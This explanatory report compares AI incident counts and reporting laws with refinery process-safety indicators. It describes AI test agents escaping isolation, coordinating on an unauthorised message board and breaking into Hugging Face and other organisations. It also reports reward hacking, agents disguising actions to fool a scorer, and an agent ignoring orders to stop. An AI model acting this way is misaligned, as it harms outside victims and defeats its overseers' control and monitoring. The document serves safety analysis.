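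Closing a recommendation means that the CSB accepted what the recipient had done about it, not that it found accidents had become less likely. For example, the review credits BP with tracking overdue inspections and tests. BP had already chosen this indicator in 2009, but it had no numbers to report and left the line empty in its Gulf of Mexico figures for that year. BP may well have filled the gap by the time the CSB closed that recommendation in 2013, but a company can have an indicator without using it.

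The one recommendation still open is addressed to OSHA. American plants must review how changes to their equipment and procedures affect safety, and the CSB wants OSHA to require the same for budget cuts, staff cuts and reorganisations. The CSB concluded that the Texas City disaster would have been less likely if BP had done such reviews. Compliance with the rules on reviewing changes is a typical Tier 4 indicator, so a refinery that completes every legally required review can report a perfect score even if it cuts its maintenance budget that year without considering the effect on its pipes.

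## What do counts of AI incidents record?

American refineries report serious leaks under a common definition and divide the number by hours worked. Companies that build or use AI systems have no comparable arrangement, so the best-known counts of AI incidents come mostly from news reports. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and some definitions include events that nearly did. The counts have risen quickly since 2022, but we can't tell from the totals alone whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous.

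### Who counts, and what qualifies

Anyone can submit a news article or another public document to the AI Incident Database, which has been online since 2020. Its editors decide whether the document describes a new incident, adds to an existing record or falls outside the rules. Wei and Heim (2026) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the top contributors come from civil society rather than industry or government.

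*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a meaningful part. The database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They record what public sources allege and do not investigate every claim themselves.

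Near misses count only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. At a refinery, by contrast, a relief valve opening as designed counts as a Tier 3 event.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead of volunteers to collect news in many languages and group articles about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* distinguishes incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Near misses therefore count as hazards, but so do much vaguer dangers. For example, one entry in the monitor from September 2026 is about a speech in which China's minister of state security warned of threats from AI.

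The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, takes its yearly total from the AI Incident Database, so it is not a separate count. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the report, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large increase if the incidents were independent. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025. By September 2026 the monitor held roughly 17,000 incidents and hazards.

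A stricter count would leave out many of those 17,000 entries. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They merged duplicates and kept only the OECD entries in which AI had contributed to actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor.

### What kinds of incident are in the database?

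Between May and July 2026 the AI Incident Database added 148 records, which Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted into ten groups:

| Group | Records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | A cloned voice of a man's daughter in a $13,000 extortion |
| Political and civic manipulation | 25 | Fake campaign videos before an election in Kosovo |
| Errors in legal, official and news documents | 19 | Court filings that cite invented cases |
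| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | A robotaxi that drove into a flooded road |
| Sexual deepfakes and abuse images | 12 | Fake nude pictures of classmates |
| Privacy, reputation and other fakes | 12 | A false announcement of an actor's death |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusions | 11 | A chatbot that allegedly reinforced a man's delusions |
| AI agents and cyberattacks | 11 | An agent that tried to delete emails despite orders to stop |
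| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 | A wrongful arrest after a false facial match |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Software that allegedly scored job applicants in secret |

Deepfakes (fake images, videos or voices made with AI) are most common in four groups: scams, politics, sexual images and other fakes. Together, these groups make up just over half of the records.

Agents are AI systems that can take actions on their own, such as sending emails or running programs. In at least six of the 11 records in the agent group, people used AI to attack others or tricked an AI system into misbehaving, so the total is not a count of agents that acted without authority. The batch also leaves out several important agent cases from late July because Atherton processed them too late.

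Each record counts as one, however much harm it describes. Software that misread graduates' names at a ceremony counts the same as a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. The recordable injury rate has the same weakness. MIT runs a tracker in which a language model rates the severity of the database's incidents across ten categories of harm. Readers can use the ratings to look at the worst cases separately, but the ratings can only be as good as the press reports they are based on.

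The mix of records also depends on what the editors look for. After reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the country's media for older cases, and at least 15 of the 148 records concern Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

### Why a rising total is hard to interpret

A raw count combines how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm and how often somebody reports the harm, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Written as a formula:

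**recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that reaches the database**

If AI use triples, harm per use halves and the press reports twice the share of the harm, the number of recorded incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though each use has become safer.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for one kind of harm. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

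| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times as many |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

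By these estimates, each conversation was safer, although the total harm grew. Somebody who saw only the incident counts would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

The estimates are less certain than they look in the table. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the total by the share they took to be harmful, so the improvement per conversation comes entirely from that share. They took the share from OpenAI's figures on how its models handled "challenging" conversations about suicide and applied it to every company's chatbots. If other chatbots improved less, or if ordinary conversations differ from challenging ones, the improvement could be much smaller. Their model gave only a 59 percent probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen.

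Even if the estimates are far off, the databases contain only a tiny fraction of the cases. Only six of the 12 records for 2025 were about individuals. Three described safety tests, and three described problems across a whole platform or several cases together. The researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD's 77 entries, which left three individual cases.

More press coverage can raise a count even if nothing else changes. The OECD says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share adjusts for growing interest in AI, but not for how much AI is used. If newspapers published more stories about AI companies' share prices, incidents would become a smaller share of AI news even if nobody were safer.

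Editors also keep adding old events. In the batch from May to July 2026, 40 of the first 100 records concern events from before 2026, including one from 2020. Stanford HAI therefore cautions that totals for past years can change. The counts also depend on how fast the editors work. Atherton (2025) listed 101 new records for August to October 2025, and Atherton (2026) listed 108 for the next three months. The increase to 148 in the May to July 2026 batch could reflect more incidents, more research by the editors, or both.

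The rules for dividing events into records can have a similar effect. Under the current guide, editors may keep one record for a whole scam campaign as well as separate records for cases within it, so a campaign with five known victims could produce one record or six. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a repeated failure, or one model harming many people, counts as one incident or many. The editors argued in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

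### The missing denominator

The AI Incident Database reports that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Without the number of passenger miles, nobody could tell whether a change in deaths came from safer planes or from a change in how much people fly.

AI has no single unit of use comparable to passenger miles or hours worked. Miles would work for robotaxis, conversations for chatbots and decisions for hiring software, but these units can't be added together. Companies also rarely publish such figures, and Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public. A single denominator for all AI would probably not be very informative anyway, since a million requests for recipes and a million requests to manage bank accounts carry very different risks. Separate rates for separate uses would be more informative,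 but calculating them would require counts of each use.

Many near misses are missing too. In an early set of 100 classified records from the AI Incident Database, 41 were cases of harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody. There is no obvious reason why near misses should be rarer than harm in AI, so the database probably has fewer of them because journalists seldom hear about them and its editors exclude most events that a built-in safeguard stopped.

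Wei and Heim also repeat the claim that reducing near misses can reduce harm. As with Heinrich's triangle, this depends on whether the near misses and the harm have the same causes.

### What companies must report by law

Companies can find out about incidents long before the press does, but they seldom publicise them. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had mentioned only 33 of them, fewer than 2 percent, in those filings. New laws in Europe and the United States require some companies to report the worst incidents to the authorities.

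The European Union's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident". According to Sidhu and colleagues, this means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

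Article 73 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and the reports go to national authorities. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and their makers report to the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is one of four things:

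- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

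New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

| Duty | Deadline | Applies from | Covers events without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | In practice, December 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | August 2025 | No |
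| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 | Only deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 | Only deception by a model |

As of December 2026, only Article 55 and SB 53 are producing reports in practice. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers the same systems, so it can have little effect before those dates.

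Suppose a frontier model switches off its developer's monitoring during ordinary work, and staff notice before the model does any damage. The developer would have to report this in California if it materially increased catastrophic risk, but not in the EU, because it caused no harm. If the same thing happened in a test designed to provoke it, California would not require a report either.

The rule on stolen weights has a larger gap. A thief who copies a frontier model could misuse it for years, but the theft counts as a critical safety incident only once it leads to death or injury. A refinery with a similar rule would report a large gas leak only if it hurt somebody.

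These duties also leave out most of the incidents in the public databases. A deepfake scam in which one victim loses his savings is unlikely to be a serious incident under the EU's definition, and it falls far below California's threshold. The legal reports will therefore count mostly different events from the databases.

Other countries also have reporting duties, but researchers disagree about which ones count. Mengesha and colleagues found no mandates specific to AI beyond the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. Wei and Heim had earlier listed South Korea and China, where companies must report illegal content to the government. Whether illegal content is an AI incident depends on the definition.

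### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and identified seven choices that shape any such system. Here is how the AI Incident Database and the new laws compare:

| Design choice | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning | Mainly accountability | Mainly accountability |
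| Who reports to whom | Anyone, to the editors | Companies, to national authorities or the AI Office | Frontier developers, to the state |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights and some security | Mainly safety and rights | Safety and security |
| How far an event must go | Harm or a near miss | Harm | Harm, except for deception by a model |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory |
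| Who knows the reporter's identity | Often the public, through a leaderboard of submitters | The authority | The authority |
| What happens afterwards | Editors publish a record | Authorities may investigate | The state receives the report but need not publish it |

The choice of purpose affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching lessons and holding people responsible, because people who expect a penalty are less willing to report. American aviation uses separate systems for the two. Airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and others can also send voluntary reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. NASA's system has received more than two million reports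 since 1975.

AI has no equivalent of the voluntary system, and copying it may not be enough. American railways tried a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim expect similar difficulties with AI developers, who compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. California does have a hotline for reports from the public.

Mandatory systems depend more on precise definitions, because companies have a reason to look for exemptions. Some American states did not require companies to report data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had taken the key too. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. The exception for stolen weights that have not yet hurt anyone could give AI developers a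 similar reason not to report thefts.

The public may learn little even if companies report fully. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive, and that the American laws don't require publication either. An AI company could therefore report every serious incident on time without any of them appearing in the public databases, unless a journalist found out.

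## Do frequent small AI incidents draw attention away from catastrophic risks?

BP's managers watched an injury rate that mostly reflected cuts, falls and sprains, so they could learn little from it about the risk of explosions. People who follow AI incidents could make a similar mistake. The totals they see consist mostly of scams, fake images and other everyday harms, which may have little to do with catastrophic AI risk. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that misuse, an accident or loss of human control leads to an AI-related event with mass casualties or comparable damage.

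The argument from Texas City to AI depends on three premises:

- Frequent small harms dominate the counts.
- Those harms have different causes from catastrophes.
- Attention and money follow the counts.

The argument depends on all of these assumptions. If scams and catastrophes had the same causes, for example, work to prevent scams would also make catastrophes less likely. And if regulators and companies ignored the totals, a misleading total would do little damage.

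Few writers seem to have made this argument about AI, although several have made related ones. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, an article in a process safety newsletter, warns that people are handing control to systems they do not fully understand. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, from the same newsletter, adds that long periods without incidents can make a plant's staff complacent. Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan, in *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, compare failures of process control with failures of self-driving vehicles. Wei and Heim draw on nuclear power and workplace safety, and cite the theory that severe accidents are inevitable in complex systems. But they are mainly interested in how to collect reports, not in whether many minor reports could hide a major danger.

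### Small harms in the counts

The premise that small incidents dominate the counts is mostly true of the public databases. Deepfakes accounted for just over half of the 148 records that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. In late July and early August, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked, or tried to attack, outsiders' systems during tests. At one record per incident, those disclosures would add about five records.

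"Small" is a misleading word for some of these harms. A chatbot that encourages someone to kill himself may contribute to a death. Such cases usually hurt one person at a time, though, so they are more like a fatal fall from a ladder than a refinery explosion.

Small incidents don't dominate the reports that the law requires in California and the EU, because those reports leave out most everyday harms. However, the public may never see those reports.

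### Sorting AI incidents by cause

Studies of workplace accidents suggest that small accidents can warn of large ones if both involve the same hazard. One can sort AI incidents in a similar way, by asking which barriers had to fail and whether a catastrophe would have to get past the same ones. This is a rough attempt:

| Incident | Barriers that failed | Catastrophe it might warn of |
|---|---|---|
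| A cloned voice persuades a parent to pay a ransom | The victim's check on who is calling | None that is obvious |
| A lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented | The lawyer's check of the sources | None directly, but people may also fail to check AI output in more dangerous work |
| Criminals use AI to break into company networks | Safeguards against misuse; the victims' network security | A cyberattack on power or water supplies |
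| An agent takes actions that nobody authorised | Limits on its access; monitoring; orders to stop | Loss of human control |

A bank could prevent many voice scams by calling customers back before it makes large transfers, but this wouldn't stop an AI agent that has escaped its test environment. A fall in scams is therefore not evidence that loss of control has become less likely, just as a fall in cut fingers is not evidence that forklift accidents have.

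A small incident can be relevant to catastrophic risk when an agent exceeds its authority. One record from the 2026 batch describes an agent that tried to delete emails despite orders to stop. Lost emails are not a catastrophe, but the barrier that failed was an order from a human, and people would rely on the same barrier if an agent were doing something much more dangerous.

Misuse can also have precursors. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a campaign in September 2026 in which attackers used AI to exploit flaws in print-management software. The security firm GreyNoise found at least 440 compromised installations, belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries. Print servers matter much less than power stations, but an attacker could use some of the same skills and tools against both.

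So the premise about causes holds for most of the records, but not for the small share that involve agents and cyberattacks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It intended most of the agents to work separately and without open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions, set up an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network. A research model that OpenAI had kept for internal use was mainly responsible.

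*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 passwords and other secrets stored at OpenAI. Nobody reported any injuries, and OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

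Milder events of the same kind had come first, and OpenAI's staff had noticed some of them. The information about the June alert comes from Axios, and the rest from OpenAI's own account:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the board or see its importance |
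| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to a shared software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the tests could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the same service until it failed | The security team closed one route, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new board, got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI discovered the activity after another alert on 19 July |

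The events before the attack were precursors. By the end of June, agents had defeated the barriers that separated them from one another and from the internet. Both barriers depended on the same service, so this was a common-cause failure. The remaining protection was a monitoring system and staff who could stop the tests. The monitoring worked on 27 June, but the staff let the tests continue.

A week later the security team repaired the service without realising that agents had been using it to cooperate. Agents had a new message board the same day OpenAI finished the repair.

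OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A fair judgment of the staff would also depend on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a count of minor harms had distracted them. They had seen the right kind of event and underestimated it. The CSB has quoted the process safety expert Trevor Kletz on this kind of failure in the chemical industry. He thought that accidents happen because "we do not use available knowledge", rather than because nobody knows how to prevent them.

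Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and looked mostly at the events of 7–13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's planned remedies and the training incidents in May and June, so the account of what staff knew beforehand is OpenAI's own. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

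### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's breakdown, in which the three incidents occurred across six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

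IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes how the incidents differed. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after identifying the system as real. Another model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. A third model stopped when it concluded its target was real.

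The earliest of these cases happened in April, about three months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic did not know about it until it searched its records, and two of the three organisations had not noticed anything either. This resembles a refinery tower overfilling and draining again without anyone noticing.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times. In ten of those runs, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to a passage from its technical paper that Willison quotes. They took place from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging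 Face incident.

Agents misbehaved in about 8 percent of AISI's runs and 0.004 percent of Anthropic's, a difference that probably reflects the tests more than the models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters.

Containment failed for different reasons in these cases, although they look alike in a list of incidents. OpenAI's agents found ways through it. Anthropic's test environments were misconfigured, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). AISI's agents didn't have to break out. Better isolation might have prevented the first breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic, but AISI would have had to change its test design. Training agents to stay within their task could have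 helped in every case.

### Did anyone count the milder events?

METR had been collecting them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 events in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, and 25 of these involved some deception as well. METR began the list for an assessment in February and March 2026. It took the events from the following sources:

| Source | Incidents |
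|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Safety documents that Anthropic published with its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Anonymous reports from companies | 2 |

METR does not credit any of them to an incident database. This suggests that news reports are a poor place to look for this kind of precursor, although the databases may have included some of them. METR's list is also incomplete. METR included only the most interesting of the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its own tests, and it could not rule out much worse incidents that companies had missed or kept to themselves.

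No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence in any of the 44 incidents. The agents in July went further in one respect, by disguising some of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, though only on a small scale and apparently to fool an automated scoring system, not people.

The public databases could not have included the most important precursors before the attack, because only OpenAI's staff knew about the warnings in May and June, and nobody had noticed Anthropic's breach in April. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) describes a similar problem that came to light in India in October, when agents under test were reported to have read confidential business records. None of the affected organisations detected this, and the government's cybersecurity agency,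 CERT-In, learned of it because AI companies volunteered the information. An official said the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and called the damage relatively limited, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*.

This failure differs from the one in the Texas City argument. Even an analyst who ignored every deepfake in the public databases would not have found the April breach, because the databases did not include it.

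### Does attention follow the counts?

OSHA concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, a precedent for frequent small incidents drawing attention away from catastrophic risks. An AI regulator that assigned staff by number of incidents would put most of its staff on deepfakes. But no published study appears to have measured whether regulators or AI companies assign staff this way.

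The reaction to the Hugging Face attack suggests that a single dramatic event can attract more attention than any count of incidents. After this one attack, Anthropic reviewed its tests and temporarily halted some of its work, and OpenAI isolated the research model and delayed large training runs. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general also sent OpenAI a subpoena.

Earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had assessed the risk from agents that developers were using internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. So at least some people inside and outside the companies were examining loss of control directly, regardless of what the databases contained.

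This is only weak evidence against the premise. Regulators and journalists also gave BP a great deal of attention after the explosion, but the argument is about what people overlook before a disaster. A few examples of attention to catastrophic risks also aren't enough to tell whether there would have been more without the everyday harms.

Most of the public debate has been about the opposite worry, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords took a similar view, saying that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. But a Lords committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and that there were no early-warning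 indicators for them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news items about existential risks from AI, about its immediate risks or about its benefits, and a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effects of reading about existential risks, in points on each scale:

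| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | No significant effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

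The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. It narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest study. In that study, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich statement that public debate should not be "either-or".

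These results make it less plausible that more concern about one AI risk always means less about another. But they do not test the argument from Texas City. Hoes and Gilardi had a group read about immediate risks, but do not report how this changed the group's concern about catastrophe. Their data are public, so other researchers could estimate the effect.

Even that result would not settle the question. People can become more worried about two dangers at once, but a safety team has to divide its staff between them. The participants also answered right after reading a few news items, while managers at Texas City saw injury rates for years and knew that the figures counted for or against them. A more direct experiment would show one group a yearly total of AI incidents and another group the same incidents sorted by hazard, then ask both to divide a fixed safety budget.

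Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied campaign messages and found that public concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. If so, news of everyday harms might win support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, rather than draw attention away from it. But the researchers work for advocacy and policy organisations, and more concern about jobs may not lead to better control of AI agents.

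### The case for counting small harms

Even if we can learn nothing about catastrophes from deepfakes, the people they hurt have a claim to protection. BP was not wrong to try to prevent falls and cuts. A refinery that stopped recording injuries would be no safer from explosions, and its workers would be worse off. Victims of AI scams would likewise be worse off if nobody counted the scams. If the argument from Texas City works, it is a reason to keep separate figures for separate hazards, including the common ones.

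Counting everyday harms can also build institutions that later handle worse ones. Wei and Heim note that American reports of pesticide harm come from farm workers, doctors, poison centres and many public agencies, because no single group sees all of it. They expect knowledge of AI harms to be just as scattered, and add that AI can cause harms that traditional safety science did not anticipate, such as psychological manipulation. People who already know where to report a chatbot's bad advice may be the first to report a new kind of harm.

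The 2026 cases show a limit to public reporting. Many of the organisations that AI agents broke into did not know it had happened, so they could not report it. The evidence was in the developers' own records, and a better public hotline would not have uncovered it.

The strongest reply is that some small incidents and some large ones have the same causes. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face largely to reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring system worked, while OpenAI put more emphasis on their search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, as models had done in more than 100 of METR's harmless cases. OpenAI also found that some training had rewarded similar behaviour. Training models not to cheat on ordinary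 programming tasks might therefore also make such attacks less likely.

The test made cheating more tempting because it included tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 198 of its 898 tasks but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer could look for this problem in low-stakes tests, long before any agent attacked a real company.

Small and large incidents can also result from the same weaknesses on the victims' side. The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms* reports that the agents got in through familiar security failures, such as passwords and keys left in public code. Criminals look for the same things. A company that counts and removes exposed passwords after a minor theft would also be harder for an agent to enter. This is the narrow form of the common-cause hypothesis, which covers only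 events of the same kind and so doesn't extend to fake videos of politicians.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The barrier calculation for a chemical plant assumes that each barrier fails at a certain rate. Unlike corrosion, deliberate attackers can look for the plant with the worst inspectors, wait until a barrier is weak, or try again until they get through, so test results may make the barriers look better than they are. A group planning one large attack may also avoid small ones, which would leave no precursors to count. CERT-In found that attackers with AI tools were getting from first entry to final damage in hours instead of days, so even a good warning might come too late.

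AI systems also change much faster than refineries. The API recommends five-year averages for serious leaks, which makes sense when most of the equipment is still there after five years. OpenAI began the training runs that led to the Hugging Face attack in May and June 2026, and the attack came in July. A five-year average of agent incidents would mostly cover systems that developers had already replaced.

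Experts have not agreed on a model of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts could quantify the danger at Davis-Besse because their event trees set out the steps to core damage. For loss of control of AI, experts disagree about what the steps are and whether some of them are possible. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", but there was no accepted method for working out whether the chance of catastrophe had been 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million. Analysts can still rank incidents roughly, since an event in which agents defeat several barriers deserves more attention than one in which a user notices a mistake and stops the program.

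AI is easier to study than a refinery in one way, because developers can search the records of old test runs. Anthropic published the results of its search through 141,006 of them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Refinery managers usually depend on what somebody wrote down about past near misses. The advantage depends on reliable records, and the disguised actions in OpenAI's transcripts are a reason to doubt that the records will always be reliable.

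Finally, BP was one company. Its directors could have asked for regular process safety figures at any time, and when they watched the wrong number, the whole company was affected. No single body is in that position with AI. The EU's AI Office, American states, CERT-In and AISI each see some incidents, and volunteers and journalists see others. One misleading total is therefore less likely to distract everybody, since one body can work on scams while another watches agents. But an agent could also exceed its authority in a test at one company, then in a test at another, without any regulator hearing of both.

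## What would process safety indicators for AI measure?

A regulator that heard about every rogue agent would still need a common way to record the events. Refineries got one from RP 754, the American oil industry's four-tier standard for process safety indicators. AI developers have no equivalent, but they have begun to publish some of the figures such a standard would need.

### An illustrative table

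The table below illustrates how the four tiers could be adapted to an imaginary company that develops advanced AI. It is not an existing or proposed standard. "Safeguard" is the AI industry's usual word for a barrier.

| What to count | Who could count it | Denominator | How somebody could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Harmful events outside the company**, such as an agent breaking into another firm's servers | The developer, victims, regulators | Hours of agent activity, separately for each kind of use | Blame the customer or a contractor, so that the event doesn't count |
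| **2. Unauthorised actions stopped before harm**, such as an agent trying to copy a password | The developer, from its logs; outside evaluators could check a sample | Hours of agent activity that somebody monitored | Monitor less, or give agents such broad permission that little is unauthorised |
| **3. Safeguards found not working when needed**, such as a filter that somebody had left switched off | The developer, outside testers | Number of times the safeguard was needed, including in tests | Test only with easy cases |
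| **4. Upkeep**: tests done on time, share of agent activity monitored, overdue safety fixes | The developer's safety staff, an auditor | Tests due; all agent activity; all fixes due | Run superficial tests, monitor harmless activity first, postpone deadlines |

The rows are not in order of danger. If a monitor stops an agent from copying a password, at least one barrier has worked. A monitor that has been off for months may be more dangerous, even if no agent has taken advantage of it.

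One event can also belong in more than one row. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests in 2026. The break-ins caused harm outside the company (row 1), and they were possible because the test environments were misconfigured (row 3).

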